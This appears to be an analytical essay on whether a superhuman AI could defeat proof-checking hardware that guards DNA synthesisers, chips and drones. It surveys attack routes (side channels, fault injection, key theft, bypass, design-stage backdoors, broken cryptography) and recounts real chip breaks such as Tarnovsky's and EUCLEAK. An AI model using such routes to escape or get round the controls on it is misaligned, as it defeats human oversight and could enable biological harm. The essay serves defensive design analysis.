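# Whether a superhuman AI could defeat tamper-resistant proof-checking hardware

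## Proof-checking hardware and the attacker it has to stop

Proof-checking hardware allows an action only after checking a proof, or a signature, that the action meets a fixed rule. The action might be starting a large computation, flying a drone or making a strand of DNA. Some researchers want to put such hardware between advanced AI systems and the machines through which an AI could do serious harm, so that safety would no longer depend on the AI's good behaviour. The hardware then becomes the target. People have broken many secure chips, usually with the chip on a laboratory bench, but how far their experience applies to a superhuman AI is an open question. Here, a superhuman AI is one that is better than the best human specialists at every mental task an attack needs, but does not necessarily have a body or a laboratory of its own.

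### The 2023 proposal

The best-known proposal for proof-checking hardware is in *Provably Safe Systems*, by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro (2023). They think that training an AI to follow human preferences may make bad behaviour rarer, but is too weak a defence against a hostile system or a hostile person who controls one. They also don't want a small group of humans to decide which actions to allow, because an AI could persuade, bribe or blackmail them. Instead, they propose requiring a mathematical proof that an action obeys the rules, and having a simple machine check the proof.

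Proof-checking hardware relies on proofs being easier to check than to find. A formal proof is a string of symbols in which each step is either an axiom or follows from earlier steps by a permitted rule. A program checks a proof by going through the steps in order, which takes time proportional to the proof's length. Finding a proof requires searching among all the strings that might be proofs, and the number of those grows exponentially with length. If each symbol could take two values, there would be 2<sup>n</sup> strings of length n, which is about a million for n = 20 and about a trillion for n = 40. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to shorten the search by splitting problems up. For n = 20, finding two separate proofs of length n means searching about two million candidates (2<sup>n</sup> + 2<sup>n</sup>), while finding a single proof twice as long means searching about a trillion (2<sup>2n</sup>).

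The AI may write the code and the proof but not the checker, which stays small however good the prover becomes. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a 300-line Python checker for Metamath, a language for formal mathematics. Tegmark (2023), in *Provably Safe AI*, a talk given a few months later, said 350 lines, and Omohundro, in *Regulating AGI*, a later essay, pointed to a program of 708 lines. A careful programmer could read all of a program of any of these lengths. People need to understand the rule and the checker, but they don't have to follow the proof, which may be far too long for a human.

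Tegmark and Omohundro use the term *provable contract* for secure hardware that checks compliance with a formal specification before allowing a physical action. The name extends "smart contract", a program on a blockchain that makes a payment when coded conditions hold. A provable contract could govern a drone, a graphics processor or a chemical plant in the same way. It might check a proof that software meets its specification, a zero-knowledge proof (which establishes a statement without revealing the secret behind it), or just a digital signature. A *provable meta-contract* controls how people create and change other contracts, for example by setting the voting rules.

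In 2023 the supply of proofs was an obvious weak point. The best system that Tegmark and Omohundro could cite proved 82.6 per cent of Metamath theorems. By October 2026 Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, could treat AI provers as an ordinary tool, and they worked out a software version of the scheme in detail. An AI agent runs inside a program they call the Airlock, and every tool call the agent makes must come with a proof. The Airlock forms the statement that needs proving, so the agent cannot swap in an easier one. Its core is this:

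for every state s′ such that D(i, s, s′), the constraint C(s′) holds.

Here s is the state before the call, i is the call's input, D is a model of everything the tool might bring about, and C is what the parties agreed must stay true. The proof has to work for every starting state that the agent cannot rule out from what it sees. D must also allow at least one outcome, because "every outcome is safe" is trivially true of a call for which the model lists no outcomes. In the worked example, a travel agency's agent tries to book an unrated partner hotel under a contract that requires a rating of at least 7 out of 10. The statement is false, so no proof of it exists, and the Airlock stops the booking without having to work out why the agent wanted that hotel.

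A proof of this kind is only as good as C and D. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not that their dates match, so every proof is valid but the trip is useless. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, argues more generally that a proof relative to a world model leaves open whether that model matches the world. This objection is especially serious for the device itself, since a model of the device would have to include whatever an attacker can do to a piece of silicon. Tegmark and Omohundro don't claim to have such a model. They list a formal framework for hardware, and proofs of detection for every physically possible attack, among the problems they invite others to solve. Their central argument, that no intelligence can do what is provably impossible, applies to a real chip only once those problems are solved.

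### One request through a guarded DNA synthesiser

One of their examples is a DNA synthesiser that will not operate without a proof of safety. Srimokla and Petrie (2026), in *Towards Hardware-Governed Benchtop DNA Synthesizers*, have since sketched how to build something close to it. A benchtop synthesiser is about the size of a minifridge. *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (2024), from the US think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), describes the usual layout, in which a computer takes the sequence from the user and a microcontroller directs the motors, heaters and dispensers that assemble it. Srimokla and Petrie add a *guarantee processor*, which has to approve each run.

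Suppose a laboratory requests a stretch of DNA. The guarantee processor first obtains evidence that the sequence is acceptable. It can run an approved screening program locally, against a signed database of hazards, or send a disguised form of the sequence to an outside service such as SecureDNA, which biologists and cryptographers launched in 2022. Either way, the evidence refers to one particular sequence and screening policy without containing the sequence in readable form.

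The guarantee processor sends this bundle to a regulator, along with the device's identity and a *nonce*, a number used only for this request so that nobody can replay an old permission. The regulator checks the evidence and may also ask for the operator's credentials, a code from a hardware key, or an estimate of the machine's location based on the round-trip time of signals. If satisfied, it signs the whole request and sends the signature back.

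Finally, the guarantee processor recomputes the fingerprint of the sequence the machine is about to make and compares it with the one in the permission. Without this check, an operator could get approval for a harmless sequence and then make a different one. If the signature is valid and the fingerprints match, the run starts, and sensors compare the flow of reagents with the schedule implied by the approved sequence. In a laboratory with no network connection, staff can bring in the permission on a hardware token. According to IFP, SecureDNA already does this on benchtop machines.

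The evidence here is a signed record that a screening program found no match, not a mathematical proof that the DNA is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper whose co-authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, describes a more ambitious version in which an AI would verify that a sequence's risk stays below a set bound, using a model of how molecular structure relates to disease. Nobody has such a model. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that strong guarantees about the real-world behaviour of synthesisers or drones will arrive in the near term. The signature version avoids that difficulty by guaranteeing only that the machine makes nothing unapproved. However, a signature can be trusted only while its key stays secret, a weakness that a pure proof checker lacks because it relies on the public axioms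 of mathematics.

### The parts and their names

The *root of trust* is the chip, or part of a chip, that starts a system securely and provides evidence of what software it runs. In the synthesiser, it has to stop anyone from loading altered firmware. Srimokla and Petrie say plainly that if this protection fails, the whole permission scheme fails. A *secure element* is a small chip built to keep keys secret from the person who holds it, like the one in a bank card. Their design puts one in every reagent cartridge, much as printer makers do with ink cartridges. A *hardware security module*, or HSM, is a larger tamper-protected device that stores keys and performs cryptographic operations for other machines. It would be the natural place for the regulator's signing key. *Attestation* is a device's signed statement of what it is and what it is running. In the scheme of Ciliberto and colleagues,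 both parties use it to confirm that the Airlock on a remote computer is the program they agreed on.

Two attack techniques are common in this field. A *side channel* leaks information through a by-product of computing, such as power use, radiation or timing. A chip that never outputs its key may still draw slightly more current for some keys than for others. *Fault injection* disturbs a chip, for example with a brief voltage change, so that it miscomputes or skips a check.

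Engineers have three similarly named protections against people who open the box. A *tamper-resistant* device is hard to open. A *tamper-evident* device shows a trace after someone has opened it, which helps only if somebody else inspects it. A *tamper-responsive* device acts when someone opens it, usually by erasing its keys (*zeroisation*). Srimokla and Petrie use all three: sealed fluid channels, an enclosure that shows signs of entry, and an air-pressure sensor that lets the guarantee processor stop the run and, optionally, heat the sample until it is useless.

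### Four ways to defeat the device

An attacker who wants the forbidden action, or just wants the guard gone, has four options:

1. Make the device accept a bad proof.
2. Steal a key and forge permissions.
3. Bypass the device, so that the machine acts without it.
4. Disable the device.

A correct proof checker by itself prevents only the first of these four, because the other three don't involve the checker's logic. Even for the first, the chip must run the checker as written. A well-timed voltage glitch can make the chip accept a proof it should reject, even if the program has no errors.

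An attacker can steal a signing key without going near the device. In the synthesiser design, the regulator holds the signing key, and the machine needs only the public key to check a signature. Srimokla and Petrie accept that whoever gets the regulator's key can authorise anything, and they suggest requiring signatures from several regulators. Someone who steals a key from inside the device could impersonate the device or its sensors. The damage depends on whether devices share secrets. Srimokla and Petrie prefer a type of cartridge signature that would not let someone who broke one synthesiser forge cartridges for all the others.

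Bypass is the option that worries them most. An operator who can get inside the machine might interfere with the reagents so that it follows the approved program and produces a different molecule. Every signature in the chain would be honest. This is why the design needs sensors on the chemistry, and it is the part its authors describe as new and hard. A cruder bypass is to use another machine. Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, observe that a malicious buyer can avoid SecureDNA's controls with a synthesiser of their own for less than $50,000. The law has only begun to close that door. A US policy of 5 November 2026 makes federally funded researchers buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesisers from approved suppliers, but it does not cover machines already in use, as Wang (王, 2026),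 in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reported. People without federal funding fall outside it too, a gap that Congress could fill with a text that already exists, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

Disabling the device may be the least serious of these attacks when the device controls a synthesiser. The design fails closed, so no DNA comes out without valid permission, and an attacker who wrecks the guarantee processor gains only an idle machine. Disabling a device matters more where stopping is itself dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, whose controller nobody can safely switch off on the road. Tamper response makes this worse, because an attacker can easily shut down a device that erases its keys when disturbed. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge this, and add that an adversary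 who uses enough energy can probably destroy any hardware. They want the surrounding network to survive such losses.

### Where the attacker stands

Which of these options are open depends on the attacker's position. An attacker who can only *send inputs* can submit requests and read the answers. A proof checker is strongest against this attacker, but it is seldom the only component that accepts inputs. Mathematicians had proved the abstract cryptography of SecureDNA secure before Sherman and colleagues examined the working system. Sherman and colleagues broke none of that cryptography, but they found that the system's custom login protocol confirmed identity in one direction only, so the hazard database and the servers holding its key did not verify who was querying them. If an honest synthesiser connected to a corrupted server, an attacker could pose as that synthesiser and get round the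 query limits that keep the hazard list secret. They built a working demonstration, and version 1.1.0 of the software contains their fix.

An attacker who *runs code on the guarded machine* has more methods available, and most plans for controlling AI already put the AI in this position, because it runs on the guarded hardware. Software can measure timing from inside the machine and can even cause physical faults. Omohundro describes "Row Hammer" attacks, in which certain patterns of memory access flip bits in memory chips and in Nvidia's graphics processors. His remedy is to run only code that provably avoids those patterns, which works only for patterns that someone has described. The guarantee that Ciliberto and colleagues prove likewise assumes that the Airlock isolates the agent it hosts.

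People have done most of their chip-breaking while *holding the device*. Someone with a synthesiser on the bench can open its hood, connect to its debugging pins or swap its reagents, and IFP lists all three as threats. Someone with a chip and a well-equipped laboratory can go further. Omohundro mentions using electron microscopes to probe and alter hardware. He is reassured by the guards and fences around large data centres, but expects that advances in robotics will require stronger barriers. An AI with no body would need people or machines to handle the device for it.

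In the remaining position, the attacker *tampers with the device during design or manufacture*, before it has any secrets to protect. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a demonstration in which a capacitor hidden in a chip gained a little charge each time the chip executed a rare instruction, and eventually opened a backdoor. A proof about the intended design would not reveal it. An AI that helps design a chip is in this position even if it has no access to the factory.

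Attackers can combine physical access with network access. An attacker might buy one device, take it apart at leisure, and use what they learn to attack another over a network.

### Three levels of AI attacker

Designers state how strong an attacker they aim to stop, and their targets vary enormously. Srimokla and Petrie aim to stop skilled hobbyists and small teams with a machine shop, and say their design would not hold against a well-resourced state. Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware that withstands a superintelligence. Whether a device is "secure against AI" depends on which AI is meant, and it helps to distinguish three kinds.

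*Present agents* are the AI systems that people can use and test today. A tester can give them a chip's firmware or a set of power measurements and see what they do, rather than guess at their abilities from first principles.

A *specialist-level AI* equals the best human specialists in every relevant field, works faster than they do, and runs in many copies at once. None of its ideas would surprise the leading expert in the field concerned, but it could supply any number of simultaneous attacks with expertise that only a handful of laboratories now have. It counts as superhuman here because no human specialist could match its output.

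An *inventive AI* finds kinds of attack that no human knows. Side channels were once unknown too, and chips leaked their keys through power use before anybody thought to measure it. Such an AI is hard to defend against because people design sensors, shields and test procedures against attacks that somebody has already imagined.

It is unclear whether the existing record of broken chips puts any bound on what a specialist-level or inventive AI could do, because human attackers made that record. They typically needed the device, costly equipment and rare skill. For a specialist-level AI, one can at least try to correct the record by assuming that the equipment costs the same and access is still needed, but that skill is almost no obstacle. An inventive AI is harder to reason about, because even a long run of failed attacks shows only that the people who tried did not find a method. Some unknown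 part of the security of chips so far may come from the limits of those people.

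## What proofs and physical limits rule out

Tegmark and Omohundro base their case for proof-checking hardware on the fact that even a superintelligence cannot prove a false statement or break a law of physics. If they are right, the record of broken chips matters much less, because none of those chips came with a proof of safety against every physical attack. Their argument is valid, but it depends almost entirely on the premise that the device matches its formal description.

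### Why the attacker's intelligence drops out

Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. A formal model lists the states the device can be in, the moves an attacker can make, and how each move changes the state.
2. Someone proves that, in this model, no sequence of moves leads from the starting state to a forbidden one.
3. The real device and the real attacker behave as they do in the model.
4. Therefore no real attacker can bring the device into a forbidden state.

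A security proof covers every sequence of moves the attacker might choose, including the best, so it does not depend on how intelligent the attacker is. Proofs of this kind usually rely on an *invariant*, a condition that is true at the start, stays true whatever the attacker does, and rules out the forbidden states.

Suppose a chip releases a secret to anyone who enters the right four-digit PIN and erases the secret after three wrong entries. In a simple model, the attacker can only enter PINs, and each wrong entry adds one to a counter. The invariant is that the counter equals the number of wrong entries so far and the secret exists only while the counter is below three. Every entry preserves this invariant, so a superintelligence that knows nothing about the PIN has the same 3 in 10,000 chance of getting the secret as a person guessing at random.

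A real chip takes a moment to write its attempt counter to permanent memory. If a small change in the current shows that a guess was wrong, an attacker can cut the power before the chip records the attempt, then try again. The attacker will find the secret in at most 10,000 attempts. The proof is still correct, but its model treats comparing and counting as a single step and leaves out power loss. A better designer would have the chip write the counter before comparing, and would add power loss to the model. The attacker might then use heat, light, or something else that the new model leaves out.

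Physical attacks typically exploit differences between the hardware and the logical model of it used in a proof. Fault injection makes the hardware change state in ways the model's rules don't allow, and a side channel uses a quantity, such as current, that a purely logical model doesn't include.

### What follows when there is no proof

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that a device without a safety proof is insecure. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that if a statement is true in every structure that satisfies a set of axioms, it can be proved from those axioms. From this and the fact that computers have finitely many states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and that a sufficiently powerful AI may well find it.

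The theorem's guarantee is a little weaker. If a safety property can't be proved from the axioms, then some structure that fits the axioms violates it, but that structure need not be the actual device. Suppose the axioms describe a chip's behaviour between 0 and 70 degrees Celsius but not at 90. Nobody can derive its safety at 90 degrees from them, because some chips that fit the description would fail there, though this particular chip might not.

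The inference works if the axioms completely describe one finite machine, including every state and every transition. Only one structure then fits the axioms, so a property that fails in some fitting structure fails in this machine. This works mainly because the machine is finite. One could in principle follow every path from the start, and the record of that search would be either a proof of safety or an attack. Gödel's better-known incompleteness theorem also does not apply to a complete finite description, since it concerns true statements of arithmetic that have no proof from a given set of axioms.

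Searching for a proof that a chip is safe may be hopeless in practice. A chip with one kilobyte of memory has 2<sup>8192</sup> possible states, a number with more than 2,400 digits. Some of its properties might have no proof short enough to write down, so even a superb AI prover could fail to prove that a safe chip is safe.

A violation can also exist but be too hard to find. An attacker could open any device that obeys a secret key or a valid signature by guessing correctly, so the claim that no outsider's input can open it is false and can't be proved. That doesn't mean a powerful AI would find the right input. Designers of these devices can only show that an attack is very unlikely to succeed or would take vast resources, and for a long random key, physics gives some idea of how much it would take.

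### The energy needed to guess a key

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, equal to kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, this is

1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules.

Suppose an attacker's computer erases just one bit for each key it tries. A 256-bit key has 2<sup>256</sup> (about 1.2 × 10<sup>77</sup>) possible values, so trying them all takes at least 3.3 × 10<sup>56</sup> joules. The sun radiates about 1.2 × 10<sup>34</sup> joules a year, so trying every key would take its entire output for 28 billion trillion years. Finding the right key would take half that on average, since it is equally likely to turn up at any point in the search.

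Assuming one erased bit per key gives an energy estimate vastly lower than what real computers use. However, a *reversible* computer, which never erases anything, could in principle go below Landauer's bound, and a computer at 3 kelvins would have a bound a hundred times lower. Even using no energy at all, a billion machines that each tried a billion billion keys a second would still need about 4 × 10<sup>42</sup> years.

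Quantum computers would nearly remove the energy barrier to searching for a key. Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method from 1996, finds one item among N in roughly 0.8 × √N steps, which for a 256-bit key is 2.7 × 10<sup>38</sup>. At one erased bit per step, the minimum energy falls to what humanity uses in about half a day. The key is then protected by time, because Grover's steps have to follow one another. A machine taking a billion steps a second would need over 8 billion trillion years. Splitting the search among many machines speeds it up only by the square root of their number. A 128-bit key is much less secure, since a million such machines would find it in under six months. No quantum computer comes anywhere near that speed, but this limit depends on the speed of the machines people can build, so it is weaker than a law of physics.

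These limits protect the key only if the attacker has to guess all of it at once. If the chip's power use shows whether a guess at one byte is right, regardless of the other bytes, the attacker can find the key's 32 bytes one at a time, with at most 256 guesses for each.

| The attacker's method | Steps | Energy at Landauer's bound | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search of all keys | 1.2 × 10<sup>77</sup> | 3.3 × 10<sup>56</sup> J | The sun's output for 2.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> years |
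| Quantum search | 2.7 × 10<sup>38</sup> | 7.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> J | The sun's output for two billionths of a second |
| Byte by byte, through a leak | 8,192 | 2.4 × 10<sup>−17</sup> J | About 60 photons of green light |

An attacker who reads the key out of the chip does not need to search for it. No law of physics prevents this, because a stored key is a pattern of electric charges or blown fuses that the right instrument can detect. The difficulty of extracting a key depends on engineering, so the astronomical figure for guessing one does not apply.

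### Whether anyone can model the device

The impossibility argument needs a model that includes everything an attacker could physically do. Dickson thinks such models are far beyond present science. His best example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to show that the landing software would not fail through its own bugs. This did not rule out a short circuit or a defective transistor in the computer, let alone guarantee a successful landing. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 per cent of the risk in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software verification would leave the other 80 per cent.

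The hardest problem Dickson raises for a sealed chip is confirming that it is the chip described in the proof. An inspector would have to compare its transistors and wires with the design and look for backdoors and manufacturing defects, which could mean taking it apart. Dickson concludes that any guarantee about a physical machine has to come with intensive and continuous inspection. But tamper-resistant packaging also keeps inspectors out, and any access added for them gives attackers a new way in.

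In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the popular software-testing tool Hypothesis, distinguishes four levels: the property people want, the specification, the implementation, and reality. Getting from each level to the next is substantially difficult. For a DNA synthesiser, the property might be that it makes nothing unapproved, and reality is a particular chip soldered into a particular machine. A proof can connect the specification to the circuit design, but the chip still has to match the design. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spend their time on threat modelling, which means listing what worries them and asking why it would or wouldn't be a problem, than on arguing about whether a world model is accurate.

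One of Omohundro's replies is that a proof can bound a physical system's behaviour without simulating it. For example, a weight on a frictionless spring has constant total energy E = ½mv² + ½kx², where k is the spring's stiffness and x is the weight's distance from its resting point. That distance can therefore never exceed √(2E/k), and proving this doesn't require calculating the weight's path. For a chip, the corresponding claim might be that every transistor switches in time as long as the supply voltage stays between two limits.

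A correct bound can be too loose to be useful. Omohundro gives the example of x − x, where x lies between 0 and 1. The simplest method takes the worst case for each x separately and concludes that the answer is between −1 and 1, although it is always 0. In the discussion under Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024), *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*, a commenter objected that such bounds become far too loose to be useful for large neural networks. Omohundro replied that better methods track how quantities depend on one another, and that in any case the plan is to bound the simple program or device that the AI proposes, not the AI itself. This seems a fair answer for a proof checker, which is among the smallest and most regular kinds of useful hardware.

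Bounding does not protect against attacks that the model leaves out. Omohundro's other reply is that the formal model should include attacks on its own assumptions. Mechanical engineers have good models of how steel beams bend, but those models fail if an adversary tampered with the steel while it was being made, so the model has to cover the steelworks as well. For the most secure infrastructure, Omohundro would want proofs that hold against any agent that obeys the laws of physics.

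Each level has its own assumptions, so this could go on for a long time. Omohundro thinks it ends at fundamental physics, citing the physicist Sean Carroll's argument that the known laws fully cover everyday energies. Critics replied that nobody can use those laws to work out how water freezes under pressure without experiments, and that engineers rely on approximations suited to each job. For now the critics have the stronger case, because knowing the fundamental laws rules out attacks that would violate them but doesn't provide a list of everything somebody with a laser and a power supply could do to a chip.

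In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro listed formal models of tamper detection as an unsolved problem. They imagine a device with sensors for temperature, pressure, acceleration, radiation, and electric and magnetic fields, and with precise rules for when to warn other devices and when to erase its secrets. The sensors would need proofs too, since an attacker can feed a camera a false picture. Someone also has to work out how much error comes from treating a physical object as a computation, and what that error allows in practice. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore argue only that a device would be secure against a superintelligence if people could correctly write down everything that can happen to it.

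### A bet on an unpickable lock

A mechanical lock is a much easier case than a chip because it has few parts, no software and no power supply. Goldhaber and Omohundro suggested a "provably unpickable mechanical lock" as a demonstration project, in which AI would simulate locks and ways of picking them, then produce a design with a proof that no picking method opens it. Omohundro proposed separating the part that reads the key from the part that decides whether the key is right. In ordinary locks the same parts do both, which lets a picker open them by feel.

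Hatfield-Dodds called this "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" and offered to bet that nobody would attempt it, or that the attempt would fail. Goldhaber accepted, staking $1,000 against $10,000. Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if there is no formally verified design that rules out mechanical picking, or if fewer than three consistent copies of the lock exist. If the locks exist, experts get until the end of 2027 to pick one, for instance in an open challenge at the hacker conference Defcon. Goldhaber wins if credible attempts fail. The design must be public beforehand and allow at least a thousand different keys. If it is unclear whether anyone made the locks, or if no expert makes a credible attempt, each side gives half its stake to charity.

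At those stakes, ignoring the charity outcome, Goldhaber breaks even with a 1 in 11 chance of winning, or about 9 per cent. In a later, undated comment, Goldhaber put the chance below 10 per cent because no relevant project had started in the previous six months. Goldhaber did not concede, however, because he was unsure how much AI alone might speed things up. In July 2026 the discussion still contained no lock or settlement, and neither seems to have been announced since. Hatfield-Dodds wins unless a lock appears by 31 December.

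That would be weak evidence that such a lock is impossible, since apparently nobody has tried very hard to make one. The discussion of terms may be more instructive than the result. One participant asked whether "picking" would include using a custom device that works in a way locksmiths wouldn't expect. Another described a fake key with pressure sensors and electronically adjustable cuts. A third argued that any definition would have unforeseen holes, so finding a good one was a large part of the challenge, and that an arbiter should settle the bet afterwards. A chip has to apply whatever definition its designers gave it, without an arbiter to judge the cases they missed.

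### Limits as a basis for engineering

Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, an essay on their 2025 report for the think tank RAND, make a more modest claim. They offer it as a hypothesis that computation, information theory and physics set limits which engineers can use to build reliable safeguards, even against a superintelligence. They don't expect perfect containment. What they hope for is to force the attacker to spend more time, computing power and energy, and to run a greater risk of detection. (They treat the persuasion of people as a separate route, which they think is uncertain and risky for the AI.)

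In their illustration, an AI called AIvan tries to read messages between two people, Alice and Bob. As AIvan's assumed abilities grow, from finding stored keys to inventing new physics, Alice and Bob add defences. They take their keys offline, shield their equipment against radio signals, and adopt *post-quantum* algorithms, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Finally, they use a *one-time pad*, a random key that is as long as the message and is used only once.

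The one-time pad is an example of a real impossibility result. If the message is 0110 and the key is 1011, Alice adds them digit by digit without carrying and sends 1101. Each of the 16 possible four-digit messages has exactly one key that would have turned it into 1101, and all the keys are equally likely. AIvan therefore can't learn anything about the message from 1101 except its length, no matter how intelligent AIvan is.

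But Bob has a copy of the key, and the proof does not cover whether AIvan can get it. The protection from physical limits also depends on the attacker's access. A signal needs some carrier to leave a room, so shielding and distance are serious obstacles to an AI that can only send inputs or run code, but not to someone who has the device on a bench. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the RAND report, is sympathetic to containment but objects that human attackers can already get past air gaps, shielded enclosures and cryptography in practice. This is a good objection to relying on any particular shielded room. An AI still cannot do literally anything, though, so designers can ask which of its options would take the most resources.

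### When the cryptography fails

Vermeer and Heitzenrater include computational difficulty among their limits, but it is a different sort of limit from the others. The one-time pad has been proved secure, whereas the security of an ordinary digital signature depends on the assumption that some mathematical problem is hard, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. Cryptographers can often prove that forging a signature is at least as hard as solving the problem, but they have not proved that the problem itself is hard. A proof that any practical signature scheme is secure would also settle P versus NP, a major open question in computer science. A device that checks signatures could therefore have a flawless proof of its logic and still depend on an unproven mathematical assumption.

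In December 2026 some of these guesses turned out to be wrong, or at least too optimistic. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement on 5 December that each company's researchers had independently found flaws in part of the cryptography the internet relies on, using unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they had always been there and human cryptographers had missed them. The companies name no algorithm and are not publishing their methods. They say there is no immediate threat to the public and that the findings don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute. Even so, they are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

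US agencies had made a similar announcement three days earlier. On 3 December NIST published a statement that also named no algorithms, as Soghoian (2026) noted in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. The most specific public hint is from Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who said he had received a briefing. In *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, Tsai (2026) quotes his advice to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two families behind most of today's digital signatures. This advice leaves open how severe the weaknesses are. An attack that cut the work of forging a signature from 2<sup>128</sup> steps to 2<sup>100</sup> would be a remarkable discovery but useless in practice, while a well-funded attacker could carry out one that took 2<sup>60</sup> steps.

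An attack of this kind would be worse for proof-checking hardware than most physical attacks. An attacker who could work out a regulator's signing key from the public key could forge permissions for every device that trusts the regulator, without touching any of them. Because the attack would need no laboratory or helpers, it suits an AI without a body better than any other way of defeating the hardware. AI models have also already found something in this area that human specialists had not.

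Broken cryptography may also compromise devices that check proofs instead of signatures. Tegmark and Omohundro would let a provable contract accept zero-knowledge proofs. Many compact zero-knowledge systems would accept certain strings as proofs of false statements, and are secure only if those strings are too hard to find. Some of these systems use elliptic curves. The principle that no intelligence can prove a falsehood applies to full formal proofs in a language like Metamath, but not to these compact proofs.

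Devices can switch to new algorithms if their makers have planned for it. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reported that because of the episode, readiness was now judged more by this ability to switch than by faith in any one algorithm. Switching is difficult in sealed hardware because a root of trust often has its signature-checking code and public key fixed in permanent memory, so that no attacker can change them. If the designers do allow updates, the device normally confirms that an update is genuine by checking a signature made with the old algorithm. Anyone who can forge that signature can install their own update. The owners therefore have to replace the algorithm before the attack becomes practical, or replace the devices.

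The new algorithms also depend on unproven assumptions. NIST's main post-quantum signature standard uses lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. AI models are now examining this replacement too, and Anthropic published research on lattice cryptography on 30 November. The two companies say the undisclosed weaknesses are unrelated to that research.

One way to authorise actions needs no such assumption. The regulator and the device share two secret random numbers, a and b, each between 0 and p − 1, where p is a prime. To approve request m, the regulator sends a tag, which is the remainder when a × m + b is divided by p. Suppose p is 11 and an attacker sees that request 3 has the tag 7. Eleven pairs of secrets fit this, and each gives a different tag for request 5, so a forgery succeeds 1 time in 11, however clever the forger is. With a prime near 2<sup>128</sup>, the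 chance is about 1 in 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>.

The regulator needs fresh secrets for every request, and the device has to store them, so anyone who can read its memory can forge permissions for it. A device that checks ordinary signatures holds only a public key and has no such secret to leak, but an attacker who can replace that key with their own can also forge permissions. Designers can choose which mathematical assumptions to rely on, but with either method the chip has to protect a few hundred bits from an attacker who may have it in a lab.

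## What human attackers have needed to break secure chips

People have often extracted secrets from chips, sometimes in a laboratory and sometimes without going near the device. Each attack required thinking, which would be much easier for a superhuman AI, but also equipment, access and patient handling.

### Six months inside an Infineon chip

In February 2010 Christopher Tarnovsky, a former US Army computer-security specialist, told a conference how he had broken a chip in the SLE 66 family from Infineon, one of the largest makers of secure elements. One version served as a *trusted platform module* (TPM), a root of trust that also stores a computer's encryption keys. Others were used in satellite television equipment and games consoles.

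The chip encrypted its memories, but its processor core had to run unencrypted instructions, so Tarnovsky set out to tap the wires that carried them. A fine mesh of circuits covered the chip, and breaking any circuit would disable the chip. The chip also had light sensors and software traps. Tarnovsky bought chips in bulk for pennies apiece, took them apart and photographed each layer. He overlaid the pictures to plan a route through an intact chip. He then used a focused ion beam workstation, which can rearrange microscopic wiring, to bridge the mesh's circuits and make holes 3 thousandths of a millimetre wide.

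According to Route Fifty's *Engineer shows how to crack a 'secure' TPM chip* (2010), Tarnovsky spent six months breaking into a TPM chip, and the same work would cost about $200,000 commercially. Once he had a method, he could reach the data in another chip in six or seven hours. CBS News' *PC Security Chip Hacked* also gives six months, but *Researcher Cracks Security Of Widely Used Computer Chip* (Wilson, 2010) gives about nine. LinuxSecurity's *Infineon SLE66 Chip Cracked By Expert At Black Hat Conference* puts the retail price of the electron microscope at around $70,000. All these figures come from journalists. The slides for Tarnovsky's talk, *Deconstructing a ‘Secure’ Processor* (2010), list the stages of the work but no dates or prices. In them he advises finding access to an ion-beam workstation, so an attacker may not have to buy one.

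Infineon replied that it had known this kind of attack was possible, but that independent tests had found it too difficult to affect many users. "You are just attacking one computer," said Joerg Borchert, vice president of its chip card and security division. That defence is reasonable for a chip that protects the files on one laptop, but less reassuring for one that guards a dangerous machine, where a single failure may be enough. Tarnovsky also told CBS News that his technique would work on every Infineon chip with the same basic design. The Trusted Computing Group, which sets the standard for TPMs, said it had never claimed that a physical attack was impossible for someone with enough time, equipment, knowledge and money.

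### A leak that about 80 evaluations missed

In *EUCLEAK* (2024), Thomas Roche of NinjaLab, a small French security company, broke newer Infineon chips without getting inside them. His main target was the YubiKey 5, a USB device that logs people in to websites by signing a challenge with a secret key that never leaves the chip. Roche held a tiny probe over the chip and recorded its electromagnetic field as it signed.

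To make a signature, the chip picks a fresh secret number k and calculates

s = (h + r × d) / k,

where d is the secret key, h is a fingerprint of the message and r is a number that the chip derives from k. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a fixed number N. The values h, r and s are public, so anyone who learns k can find the key:

d = (k × s − h) / r.

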